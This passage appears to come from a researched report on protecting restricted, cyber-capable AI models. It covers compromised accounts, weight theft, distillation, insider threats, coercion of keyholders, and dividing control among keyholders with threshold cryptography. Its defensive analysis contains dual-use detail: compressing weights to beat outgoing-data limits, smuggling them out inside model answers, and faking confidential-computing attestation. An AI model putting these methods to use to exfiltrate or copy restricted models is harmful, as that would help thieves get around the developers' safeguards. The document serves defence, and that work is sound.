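2. **End live sessions.** Changing a password or blocking new logins may leave existing session tokens working. Kirk describes an Okta feature that ends a user's sessions across supported applications in one action. Someone also has to stop any agents the account has started, since an agent may carry on after its user logs out.
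3. **Cancel keys.** This covers API keys, cloud credentials and any login method added since the compromise began. The firm should issue replacements only on a clean machine, or the malware will copy those too.
4. **Trace the outputs.** Investigators list every exploit and flaw report that the account produced or opened, starting from the earliest possible date of compromise. The date of the first alarm is usually too late. They then check where each file went.
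5. **Tell those affected.** The makers of unpatched software come first, because they can still act before an attacker does. Owners of any systems that the account attacked need to know as well, as do suppliers whose credentials it held. Investigators should phone the customer, since the intruder may be reading its email.
6. **Restore access.** The user proves her identity again, enrols a new key and starts with tighter limits. If the alarm was false, the developer should say so and restore her quickly. A week's suspension could cost a defender half of a two-week patching effort.

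The developer can time the first three steps by keeping a copied test token and recording when it stops working. Tracing takes longer and may never be complete.

### An hour, a day and two weeks

The table assumes an intruder who sends one request a minute, slowly enough to avoid most volume limits. The last column is a judgement about what he could plausibly do with a strong cyber model.

| Dwell time | Requests | What the intruder could do |
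|---|---|---|
| One hour | 60 | Copy saved findings; turn one known flaw into an exploit |
| One day | 1,440 | Finish a difficult exploit; try several targets |
| Two weeks | 20,160 | Search whole products for new flaws, add accounts and sell access |

A thief may do the most damage in the first hour if the account's history contains finished exploits. A service could reduce this loss by asking for the hardware key again before it opens old work. A day of access is enough for serious research. In a testimonial that OpenAI published, a technology chief at the security firm SpecterOps said GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished work in under a day that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI presumably chose a favourable case, but a thief needs only one such result. The Discord group had been using Mythos Preview for two weeks when Bloomberg reported it.

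Each new model also makes an hour of access more valuable. GPT-6 Cyber built 948 Linux exploits, while GPT-5.6 Sol built 166 with the same tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber the top cyber rating in its risk framework, Critical, which a model can receive if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

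The first response has to be automatic to end a compromise within an hour. A full suspension would shut out about 100 honest defenders to stop four or five intruders. Asking the user to touch their security key, or temporarily restoring ordinary safeguards, does much less damage when the alarm is false. Reviewers can then decide within a day whether to revoke access.

Speed does nothing about the accounts that the detector misses. If it catches 90% of compromises after one day and the rest last 60 days, the average dwell time is

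$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 60 = 6.9 \text{ days}$$

Catching the same 90% within an hour reduces the average only to about six days. Catching 95% after a day reduces it to just under four days. If all access also expired after two weeks unless renewed, and the renewal process removed the intruders, the average would be at most 2.3 days even with the original detector. This assumes managers question renewals instead of approving them automatically.

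## Keeping the restricted model's weights from being stolen

Suspending an account, ending its sessions and cancelling its keys will not stop someone who has copied the weights, because they can run the model unmonitored on their own machines.

### What a thief needs besides the weights

The standard work on this kind of theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, an American research organisation. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of a word on average). The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Neither requirement would delay a state or a rich criminal group for long.

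The model's trained refusals wouldn't stop someone who steals the weights either, because the thief can remove them, as Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*. With the most permissive gated models, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, the thief would hardly need to remove them.

Leading models have leaked before. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers it had approved, and about a week later somebody posted them on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Both companies had given the weights to outsiders they had chosen. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid that risk by keeping the weights and sending verified defenders only the model's answers.

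### Whether a gated model is easier to protect

A gated model has fewer users than a public one, so the developer can run it on fewer machines, make fewer copies of the weights and give fewer staff access to them. Less data also has to leave those machines.

However, a restricted model is also worth more to a thief. When a developer calls a model too dangerous for the public, it tells every intelligence service which model to steal. RAND distinguishes the standard operations of leading state hackers, who can run more than a hundred a year, from the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority. Stealing a model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cyber risk could well be one of those few.

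Hosting a model on partners' clouds creates more places to steal its weights from. Anthropic's customers can reach its models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If each of the three keeps a copy of the weights, a thief can target the weakest of four hosts, including Anthropic. As a made-up example, if each host had a 1% chance of losing the weights in a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one loss would be 3.9%.

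Having few verified users may not make Anthropic's restricted model any easier to protect from theft. Mythos 5.2 is the same model as the public Fable 5.2 with looser limits, so a thief who copied Fable's weights from any server would have Mythos as well. Anthropic therefore has to guard every machine that serves Fable as if it held a restricted model. OpenAI could keep a specialised model such as GPT-6 Cyber on far fewer machines.

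### RAND's attack routes and Security Levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry and listed 38 methods that could be used to steal a model's weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems.

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that nobody has reported |
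| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an engineer out of a password |
| Undermining the access-control system | 4 | Using a hidden backdoor in the login software |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training another model on this one's answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up a machine's electromagnetic emissions |
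| Physical access | 7 | Breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain | 3 | Corrupting software that the developer uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or extorting an employee |

Protection against one category of attack does little against the others. A developer with flawless software can still have its weights stolen by a bribed engineer or from a forgotten backup. Some attacks are also cheaper than they sound. For example, a $180 USB cable gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

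RAND also sorted attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), and defined a Security Level to match each one. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic encryption of the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, outside reviews |
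| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, an insider programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

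Eight of the 38 routes to stealing the weights are probably too difficult for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for a state. A company that has only worried about criminals may not have considered them.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The levels are a useful shared vocabulary, but they rest on expert opinion. A company could adopt every measure on the SL4 list and still lose its weights to an SL4 attacker.

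### The SL5 Standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned the highest security level, SL5, into 43 draft controls. They published version 0.1 in March, and it mostly covers things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

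The weights stay in an enclave, an isolated group of machines in a single building that runs only tested and signed code. Other machines on the developer's internal network can send requests to the model and receive its answers. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, so even an undetected thief could not remove the weights in a useful time. Anything too large to send at that rate has to leave on an encrypted drive. The draft does not specify the limit.

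Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in sequence, each from a different supplier. If each device had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 10,000. Two devices from the same supplier would probably share any flaw, so the second would add almost no protection.

The building rules are based on those for rooms where American officials read secret intelligence. They ban wireless devices, and they ban windows wherever safety codes allow it. They also require radio shielding and double interlocking doors, and two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times. The insider programme assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, rescreens staff every 13 to 18 months and monitors those closest to the weights most intensively. Thiergart and colleagues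 doubt that a private company can vet people well enough for this without government help.

A gated programme could not comply with the current draft, which prohibits all connections to outside networks. The draft's main use case is a developer whose models do AI research internally. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could keep running a model for users at SL5. A gated programme can still use the enclave design by keeping the weights on a small closed group of machines, behind a separate gateway that handles customers' logins and passes through only requests and answers.

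### Where the leading developers stand

Public estimates of developers' Security Levels (SLs) are personal judgements. In May 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads the group behind the SL5 Standard, thought most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. In August 2025, Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against the most capable states. The newest estimate, in the mid-2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. The essay cites security measures that Anthropic has published and recent lapses, including the Mythos leak, but gives no measurements.

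Thiergart and Nevo helped write the frameworks they applied, and both want more spending on security, so their estimates are not very independent. Still, nobody in this group rates any developer at SL4 in every area. If they are right, the restricted models that states most want to steal have protection designed to stop criminals and disgruntled employees.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over its network, however clever the attack. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, give this as the principle behind limits on outgoing data. A file of *S* bytes on a connection of *B* bits per second takes

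$$t = \frac{8S}{B}$$

seconds to copy. A 2 TB model is 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second a thief can copy it in 4.4 hours, between the end of one working day and the start of the next. At 10 megabits per second he needs 18.5 days, and the developer has more than two weeks to notice him.

A thief can copy the weights out faster by compressing them first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, sorted a model's weights into groups of similar values and stored a reference to each group's typical value, plus small corrections. A thief can compress a model more than a company serving customers can, because the company needs the model to run well immediately, while the thief has time to repair the damage with further training. Brown and colleagues reduced a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then retrained it on a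 billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. They call this 16-fold compression, although 14-fold would be more accurate.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full 2 TB | Compressed 16-fold | Compressed 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 28 hours | 4.4 hours |
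| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 11.6 days | 44 hours |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 116 days | 18.5 days |

The evidence for the last column is much weaker. The researchers measured how much the compressed weights of a larger model, Llama-3-70B, differed from the originals, but didn't fully test how well the model still worked. Qwen2-7B's score fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per weight, though it had far less retraining. A multiple-choice test is also a poor guide to whether a model can still write a long exploit. And if the developer already stores the weights in 4 bits each, as some do to save money, the thief can compress them much less.

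An intruder can also split the theft across sites. If 20 sites each hold a copy of the weights and each limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, an intruder inside all of them can take a twentieth of the weights from each and have the full 2 TB in 22 hours. The developer should therefore add up the outgoing traffic from every copy, including those on partners' clouds.

Splitting the weights among user accounts takes longer but is harder to detect. Brown and colleagues imagine an intruder who already controls the server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers to 200,000 accounts he controls. Each account receives ten pages of text a day, and he uses a tenth of each answer. On their assumptions, stealing a model of 1.8 trillion weights would take 6,000 days, or 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the developer has a 0.1% chance of catching him each day, compression raises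 his chance of success from 0.2% to 83%. If each account also received an image a day, the theft with compression would take less than four days.

Weights are much harder to steal this way from a gated programme, because no attacker could enrol 200,000 verified defenders. With 50 accounts each receiving ten pages a day, stealing the compressed weights through text alone would take about 2,000 years. Defenders who run AI agents receive far more text, but even at a thousand times that volume the theft would take about two years.

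Brown and colleagues tried three ways of protecting the weights themselves. Training the model to be harder to compress raised the thief's costs by only 3% to 10%. They also continually rearranged the weights so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together. This worked until they found a mathematical way to undo much of the rearrangement, although they still struggled to rebuild a whole model. The third method hides a watermark in the weights that records where and when the developer made that copy. The watermark takes a tenth of a second to add and survived further training, but they didn't test it against a thief who was trying to remove it. Giving each cloud partner a different watermark would show whose copy had leaked, but only if the thief published the weights or someone else obtained them.

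### How tight a limit a gated model can bear

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and barely affected customers, while others thought they were ineffective and harmed legitimate use. For a small gated programme, the arithmetic supports the first view.

Suppose the developer wants stealing a 2 TB model to take seven months, roughly its lead over open models, even if the thief compresses the weights 16-fold. It would have to limit outgoing data to 55 kilobits per second, the speed of a dial-up modem. At that rate, 5,000 users could each receive about 30,000 tokens a day as plain text. But a language model can predict most of what another one writes, so the answers can be compressed much further. The best lossless method that Rinberg and colleagues tested needed roughly 1.5 bits per token, against about 32 for plain text,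 which would allow each user around 630,000 tokens a day. The model's private reasoning needn't count towards the limit, because the developer can remove it before the answer leaves the enclave, as the SL5 Standard suggests.

A public service could not operate under that limit. A hundred million users who each receive ten pages a day would need about a trillion bits a day, even after the same compression. The compressed model is also a trillion bits, so a limit high enough for those users would let a thief who could use all the capacity take the whole model in a day. A gated model is easier to protect in this respect, provided the same weights don't also serve the public.

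Rinberg and colleagues also tested a far stricter limit. A weaker model outside generated questions and wrote the solution, and the strong model could reply only yes or no. Ten such replies let the weaker model fix 23% to 72% of its mistakes on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. On the easier tests, most of the gain came from the weaker model checking its own work. A penetration tester seems unlikely to get a working exploit this way.

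The developer also has to enforce the limit somewhere an intruder can't change it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic enforces its limit on outgoing data in its network, whereas SL4 calls for enforcing it in hardware. An intruder who took over the network equipment might raise the limit. An evaluator can test the limit by putting a dummy file the size of the weights inside the enclave and hiring a team to try to get it out.

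### Confidential computing

Limits on outgoing data don't stop a cloud company's own administrators from reading the weights on its machines. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts a customer's part of the memory with keys that the cloud's software never has. Before the developer sends any weights, it checks that this protection is really on, through a process called attestation:

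1. The cloud starts a protected virtual machine, and the processor computes a fingerprint of the software that loaded.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer. The graphics chip that will run the model produces a similar report.
3. The developer's key server checks both signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.
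4. If everything matches, the key server releases the key that decrypts the weights, and the protected machine unlocks them.

The cloud's administrators, its other customers and anyone who hacks its management software should then see only encrypted versions of the weights, the prompts and the model's answers. Administrators can still see how much data moves and when. The fingerprint proves only which program is running, so a flaw in the approved program could still leak the weights.

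Confidential computing can now run with little loss of speed. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models with the protection on and off. A well-configured system lost about 1% to 3% of its speed, but poor configurations lost 30% to 40%, and training lost 10% to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, and they did not test whether the protection holds.

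The protection also depends on the chip. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's H100 leaves its own memory and its links to other chips unencrypted, and that the next generation encrypts both. Outsiders have trouble checking the design because it is proprietary, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). The newer chips also still rely on the main processor for part of their protection, according to the SL5 Standard.

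That reliance matters because researchers have broken the main processor's protection. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the data passing between them. Intel's encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, so they could recognise repeated values and work out the secret key that signs attestations. With that key, they could make an unprotected machine look protected. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running work on an unprotected graphics chip, by presenting a report from another computer.

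An attacker who did this in a partner's data centre could make the developer's key server send the decryption key to an ordinary machine, then copy the weights. The attacker would need physical access to the hardware and control of the operating system, which would be hard for a remote hacker to get but easier for a corrupt technician with an accomplice. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls it a three-minute attack. Intel says it can't fix current processors with an update, and both Intel and AMD exclude such physical attacks from the protection they promise.

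Confidential computing is still worth having because the developer then has to trust only the few people who can open the machines, rather than everyone who administers the cloud. Experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth in importance among AI security priorities and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Until such a module exists, the developer can restrict its key server to a list of specific processors in guarded rooms. An evaluator can change one line of the approved software on a test machine and check that the key server does not unlock the weights.

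### Theft by the developer's own staff

Encryption against a cloud operator does not prevent theft by the developer's own engineers, some of whom need to work with the weights. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. According to prosecutors, Ding pasted text from internal files into the notes app on a work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. They also said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at an office entrance while Ding was in China.

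Ding took documents rather than weights, so a bandwidth limit designed for weights would not have stopped him. Thiergart says he took over 500 documents. Even at a generous megabyte each, 500 documents would pass through a 10-megabit-per-second limit in under seven minutes. She considers a developer's research secrets even harder to protect than its weights, since an important one may be only a few lines of code.

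In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested...* that month. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese outlet Ifeng. A hidden microphone could pick up plans, passwords or the names of people worth bribing without having to get past any of the controls on the weights.

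An employee who can read the weights directly doesn't need the network to steal them. A portable drive that writes a gigabyte per second can copy the full 2 TB in 33 minutes. RAND's main remedy is an interface that lets researchers run experiments and see results but not copy the file. Developers can also ban personal devices near the machines and require more than one person to authorize any action that exports weights. Some experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have any access to the weights, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impossible. A few dozen seems achievable for a gated model served to a few thousand people, and an evaluator can ask for the list of names.

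### Copying a model through its answers

A thief can also try to copy the model without accessing the weights file. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues recovered the exact weights of a simple classifier using only queries, and in 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of a language model. Neither method comes close to extracting a whole modern model. Distillation, or training a weaker model on the answers, is more practical, though Brown and colleagues note the result is usually much worse than the original. A limit on outgoing data can't prevent this, because the attacker takes only ordinary answers.

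A gate slows distillation. The operators Anthropic accused of distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts made 16 million exchanges. An attacker who controlled all 25 seats of a Specialized Access group and sent 1,000 requests a day from each would need 640 days to make as many. An attacker who wanted to copy only the model's skill at writing exploits would need far fewer examples, especially if they started with an open model that was already good at it.

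RAND's SL3 measures include a cap on how many requests one login can make. Developers can also withhold the model's private reasoning, which would help someone train an imitation more than the final answers do, and watch for accounts that work systematically through a whole field instead of testing one product. These checks need to work early, because the developer can close the accounts but can't take back the answers they received or any model trained on them.

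## Dividing control so that coercing one person is not enough

Every protection around the weights, and every rule about who may use the model, has at least one person who can remove it. An attacker might force such a keyholder to do any of four things.

| Forced act | What the attacker gains | Whether the developer can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Admit a user | A genuine account with looser safeguards | Yes, except for exploits the account has already produced |
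| Switch off monitoring or filters | More use of accounts he already controls | Yes, once somebody notices |
| Decrypt or export the weights | A permanent copy of the model | No |
| Stay silent about an alarm | More time for any of the above | Only if someone else also gets the alarm |

### From bribery to kidnapping

The usual controls on insiders apply to a keyholder who takes a bribe, because he is acting willingly. A blackmailed keyholder is unwilling, but he may hide the pressure just as carefully, perhaps for years, to protect his secret. His employer can make the blackmail less effective by promising that nobody who reports it will lose their job over the secret. Someone threatened with violence has less to be ashamed of and more reason to ask for help, if he can do it safely. Kidnappings tend to be short because people soon notice that someone is missing. A rule that delays sensitive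 actions by three days could therefore disrupt a kidnapping, but it would do little against blackmail because the blackmailer can wait.

There seems to be no public case of outsiders using blackmail, threats or kidnapping to get into a restricted AI model. The nearest recent case involves the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device. The criminal complaint doesn't explain what the recordings were for (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*), and nobody has alleged coercion. The lack of cases is weak evidence that coercion is rare, since a person whose family is under threat has good reason never to report it. In a May 2025 report on its security, Anthropic listed coercing employees among the ways an attacker might reach its weights.

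The closest comparison is with cryptocurrency owners, because a single owner can often move a fortune from one device. Olejnik points out in *Physical attacks on crypto holders* that an attacker can force the owner to make the transfer instead of attacking the technology. The security firm CertiK (2026) counted 52 verified attacks of this kind worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 39 a year earlier. Home invasions among them rose from one to 20. In March, for example, intruders at a house near Paris beat a couple into transferring about €900,000 in bitcoin.

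CertiK's count of these attacks is probably too low, even though the company sells protection against them. It found 33 cases in France, where the interior minister reported 77. Its $124 million figure for the money involved is less useful because it includes unpaid ransom demands. *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an estimate of actual losses by Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency.

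Violent attackers increasingly target people close to cryptocurrency owners. According to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026*, Chainalysis found that relatives or acquaintances were the targets in 25% to 30% of cases by early 2026, up from almost none in 2021. Leaked records help attackers choose their victims. French authorities allege that a tax official sold criminals confidential information about cryptocurrency investors. A list of an AI developer's keyholders and their home addresses would be just as useful to a kidnapper, so it needs protecting too.

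Of the four things a keyholder might be forced to do, exporting the weights needs the strongest division of control because it is most like a forced bitcoin transfer, which usually can't be reversed.

### Two keyholders in Belfast

Requiring two people doesn't help if the attacker can coerce both. On the evening of 19 December 2004, armed men went to the homes of two officials of the Northern Bank in Belfast. Kevin McMullan and Chris Ward were the managerial and supervisory keyholders for the bank's cash vault on the next day's late shift. The bank apparently divided the roles so that neither man could open the vault alone.

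The gang came to McMullan's house dressed as police officers, with a false story about a relative's car accident. They put a gun to his head and took his wife away. The Irish Times' *Northern Bank official tells of threats to kill wife* reports his testimony that they threatened to kill her if anything went wrong. Other gang members held Ward's parents, his brother and his brother's girlfriend at their home.

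On Monday both men went to work as usual, carrying phones the gang had given them. That evening Ward carried a bag holding about £1 million out of the bank and gave it to a man at a bus stop. Associated Press' *$42 Million Bank Robbery in Northern Ireland* describes this as a trial run to see whether anyone had alerted the police. Nobody had, so the gang sent a van, which the two officials loaded twice, so no robber had to enter the bank. The police heard about the robbery after 11 that night, roughly 25 hours after the gang arrived at the two homes.

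The gang took about £26.5 million. The Independent Monitoring Commission (2005), a body set up by the British and Irish governments, concluded that the Provisional IRA was responsible, but the IRA denied it. Prosecutors charged Ward as the inside man, but their case collapsed and the judge acquitted him.

The two keyholders worked for the same employer, on the same shift, and lived close enough together for one gang to seize both families in a night. Nobody outside the building had to agree before the money left, and nothing forced the gang to wait. The gang may also have found it easy to learn whom to target. In The Irish Times' *Northern Bank had security failures, trial told*, Ward's lawyer says the rota of keyholders hung inside a door where 35 to 40 staff, as well as cleaners, guards and delivery workers, could read it.

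### Multi-party authorization

In 2023 Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* proposed multi-party authorization, which works like a vault that needs two keys. Nobody has permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needs access must ask a colleague for it and give a business reason, and then gets it for a limited time. Anthropic wanted this rule to cover every system used to develop, train, host or deploy the most advanced models, and said that even small AI companies could manage it.

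By May 2025 Anthropic had automated the two-person rule for access to its model weights. An employee logs in with a physical security key and writes a justification, a second person approves the request when it is made, and the permission then expires automatically. OpenAI described a similar system in 2024, in which several people approve access to storage that holds its weights.

It is unclear how well these systems would withstand coercion. Anthropic's 2025 security standard covered insiders without access to machines that process the weights, but excluded those who had such access or could request it. These are the people a kidnapper would choose. Anthropic may have extended its protection since then, but outsiders can't easily check, because its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* leaves out some details of the company's current defences to avoid helping attackers.

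Coercing one of the two people may also be enough. An attacker can force an engineer to submit a routine-looking request, and a busy colleague may approve it without checking, as some managers do when they renew access. The approver should know the work well enough to spot a strange request, and should talk to the requester in person or on a video call before approving an export of weights. A frightened engineer might still sound normal, but would have to keep doing so while answering questions.

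An administrator who can reset the second approver's security key or edit the list of approvers can also defeat the two-approval rule by supplying both approvals. To check for this, an evaluator could pick several employees and work out everything each could do alone, including resetting other people's logins. The SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues would require two people for operations on the model weights, at least one of them from the most heavily vetted group. It also repeats US government advice to rotate the duty so that the same pair doesn't have time to start colluding.

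### Splitting a secret

Cryptography can enforce the rule without relying on an administrator. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a threshold scheme, in which any *k* of *n* people together can recover a secret but fewer than *k* cannot. It works because two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on.

Suppose the secret is 5 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The person setting up the scheme picks two random numbers, here 3 and 2, and writes

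$$f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x^2 \pmod{17}$$

where "mod 17" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The secret is the value at *x* = 0. Each holder gets the value at a different point:

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 10 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 2 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret without knowing the random numbers. For any formula of the form *s* + *bx* + *cx*², three times the first share, minus three times the second, plus the third, gives

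$$3(s+b+c) - 3(s+2b+4c) + (s+3b+9c) = s$$

The unknown *b* and *c* cancel. With the actual shares, 3 × 10 − 3 × 2 + 15 = 39, which leaves a remainder of 5. Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers.

Two holders together learn nothing about the secret. Holders 1 and 2 can work out that it equals 7 plus the third share, but that share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different secret. If the developer had instead cut a password into five pieces, an attacker with two pieces would have much less left to guess. Real schemes replace 17 with a prime number dozens of digits long, so that nobody can try every possibility.

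### Using a key without assembling it

Shamir's scheme is vulnerable when three holders combine their shares, because the whole secret then appears on a computer. Whoever controls that computer can copy the secret and use it later without the holders.

Threshold cryptography avoids this by having each holder use their share without revealing it. Many encryption systems decrypt a message by raising a number *c* to a secret power. Suppose the power is 5, and the system uses a kind of arithmetic in which *c*¹⁷ = 1. Holders 1, 2 and 3 calculate *c*¹⁰, *c*² and *c*¹⁵ on their own devices and send in only the results. Anyone can then combine them with the same multipliers as before:

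$$(c^{10})^3 \times (c^{2})^{-3} \times c^{15} = c^{39} = c^{17} \times c^{17} \times c^5 = c^5$$

The message is now readable, but no machine has held the number 5. The holders can also create the key jointly at the start, each adding their own random numbers, so that nobody ever knows the key.

The holders can also replace their shares without changing the secret, so an attacker has to collect enough shares between one replacement and the next. For example, adding *x* + 4*x*² to the formula turns the first three shares into 15, 3 and 3, which still give 5. An attacker who took holder 1's old share last year and the other two this year would calculate 3 × 10 − 3 × 3 + 3 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17, instead of 5.

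Dividing control works best for rare decisions. A model that serves customers needs its weights decrypted all day, so the key must be present in the machines running it, however many people approved the start-up. The holders could instead jointly sign the list of software that those machines may run. The gateway could also refuse any new organisation or change to the safeguards unless three of the five holders had signed it. A single administrator, threatened or not, could then not add an organisation or change the safeguards without replacing the gateway itself.

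### Coercion against availability

Requiring more people makes coercion harder but also makes it likelier that too few holders are available. If an attacker can coerce each of *n* holders with probability *q*, independently, the chance that he gets at least *k* of them is

$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} q^i (1-q)^{n-i}$$

The table uses an invented figure of 10% for *q* and assumes that each holder is unavailable 10% of the time through illness, travel or a lost device.

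| Who has to agree | Attacker gets enough holders | Legitimate request blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One sole holder | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two | 1% | 19% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any three of five | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| Any four of five | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five key holders makes both successful coercion and blocked legitimate requests about 12 times less likely than relying on a sole holder. Requiring all five makes coercion almost certain to fail, but blocks two in five legitimate requests. Losing one share would also destroy the key permanently, so the developer would keep a backup, which the attacker would then target.

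The advantage depends heavily on how hard each person is to coerce. If each holder has a 1% chance of being coerced, a rule requiring three of five holders fails about once in 100,000, which is roughly 1,000 times better than a sole holder. If the chance is 60%, as it might be when a ruthless state acts on its own territory, the same rule fails 68% of the time and is worse than a sole holder. A developer that divides control therefore still has to protect each holder.

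### Holders who share an employer or a country

The Belfast gang planned from the start to coerce both keyholders. An attacker who knows he needs three people will prepare to coerce three, and anything the keyholders have in common makes this easier.

Suppose half of each holder's 10% risk comes from a single event that exposes all five, such as a theft of the company's staff records or an attack on an office where they all work. The chance that a three-of-five scheme fails then rises from 0.86% to 5.1%. If the whole risk is shared, the scheme fails 10% of the time, and five holders give no more protection than one. A single government can also pressure every holder within its borders, by lawful orders or otherwise.

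The remedy is to spread the shares so that no single employer or country has the three needed. Two of the five holders might work for the developer, one for a cloud partner, one for an outside auditor and one for a non-profit organisation abroad. An attacker who took over the developer would have two shares and still need one of the other three. With a 10% chance of getting each one, the attacker would get at least one 27% of the time. Outside holders never need to see the weights, but they would slow the developer down and could refuse a request for their own reasons. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have announced such an arrangement.

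The internet's domain name system has used divided control since 2010. The system translates names such as example.org into network addresses, and a security extension called DNSSEC signs the entries so that nobody can forge them. All these signatures depend on one root key. The non-profit ICANN manages this key in two guarded buildings, in Virginia and California. Seven volunteers from various countries serve each building, and at least three have to attend a ceremony before the key can sign anything.

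Each volunteer has a metal key to a deposit box, not the signing key itself. The box contains a smartcard that helps switch on the signing device. ICANN's staff open the safes that hold the boxes and the device. Someone who kidnapped three volunteers would still have to get them past the guards and staff, and then through a scripted procedure that ICANN streams live.

The ceremonies also show how hard it is to keep a divided system available. In February 2020 a safe jammed, delaying a ceremony until a locksmith drilled the safe open. Two months later the pandemic kept most volunteers at home. Several had posted their metal keys to ICANN, whose staff used the keys on their behalf, and the ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. This was a sensible response to an emergency, but it temporarily gave one organisation control that the design had divided among several.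 The organisers had time to plan because the root key has to sign only a few times a year. An AI developer that needed three outsiders for each new customer would face such exceptions every week. Developers should therefore reserve the full procedure for exporting weights and changing the safeguards.

### Delays

In Belfast the gang needed to control the families for about a day. If large withdrawals had taken three days, the gang would have had to hold five hostages, keep two officials calm at work and avoid attention for three times as long. This is harder, though possible. According to CertiK, kidnappers in Malaysia held a South Korean man for four days in April 2026 until his family paid.

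A delay gives much more protection when other people can use it to stop the request. The system could notify all five holders of every request to export weights, and let any one of them cancel it within three days. An attacker who had coerced three holders would then have to keep the other two from objecting. If each of those two had an independent 10% chance of missing the message, both would miss it only 1% of the time. The message should go through a channel that the requester can't control, and should name the action in plain words, because people will ignore a code they don't understand.

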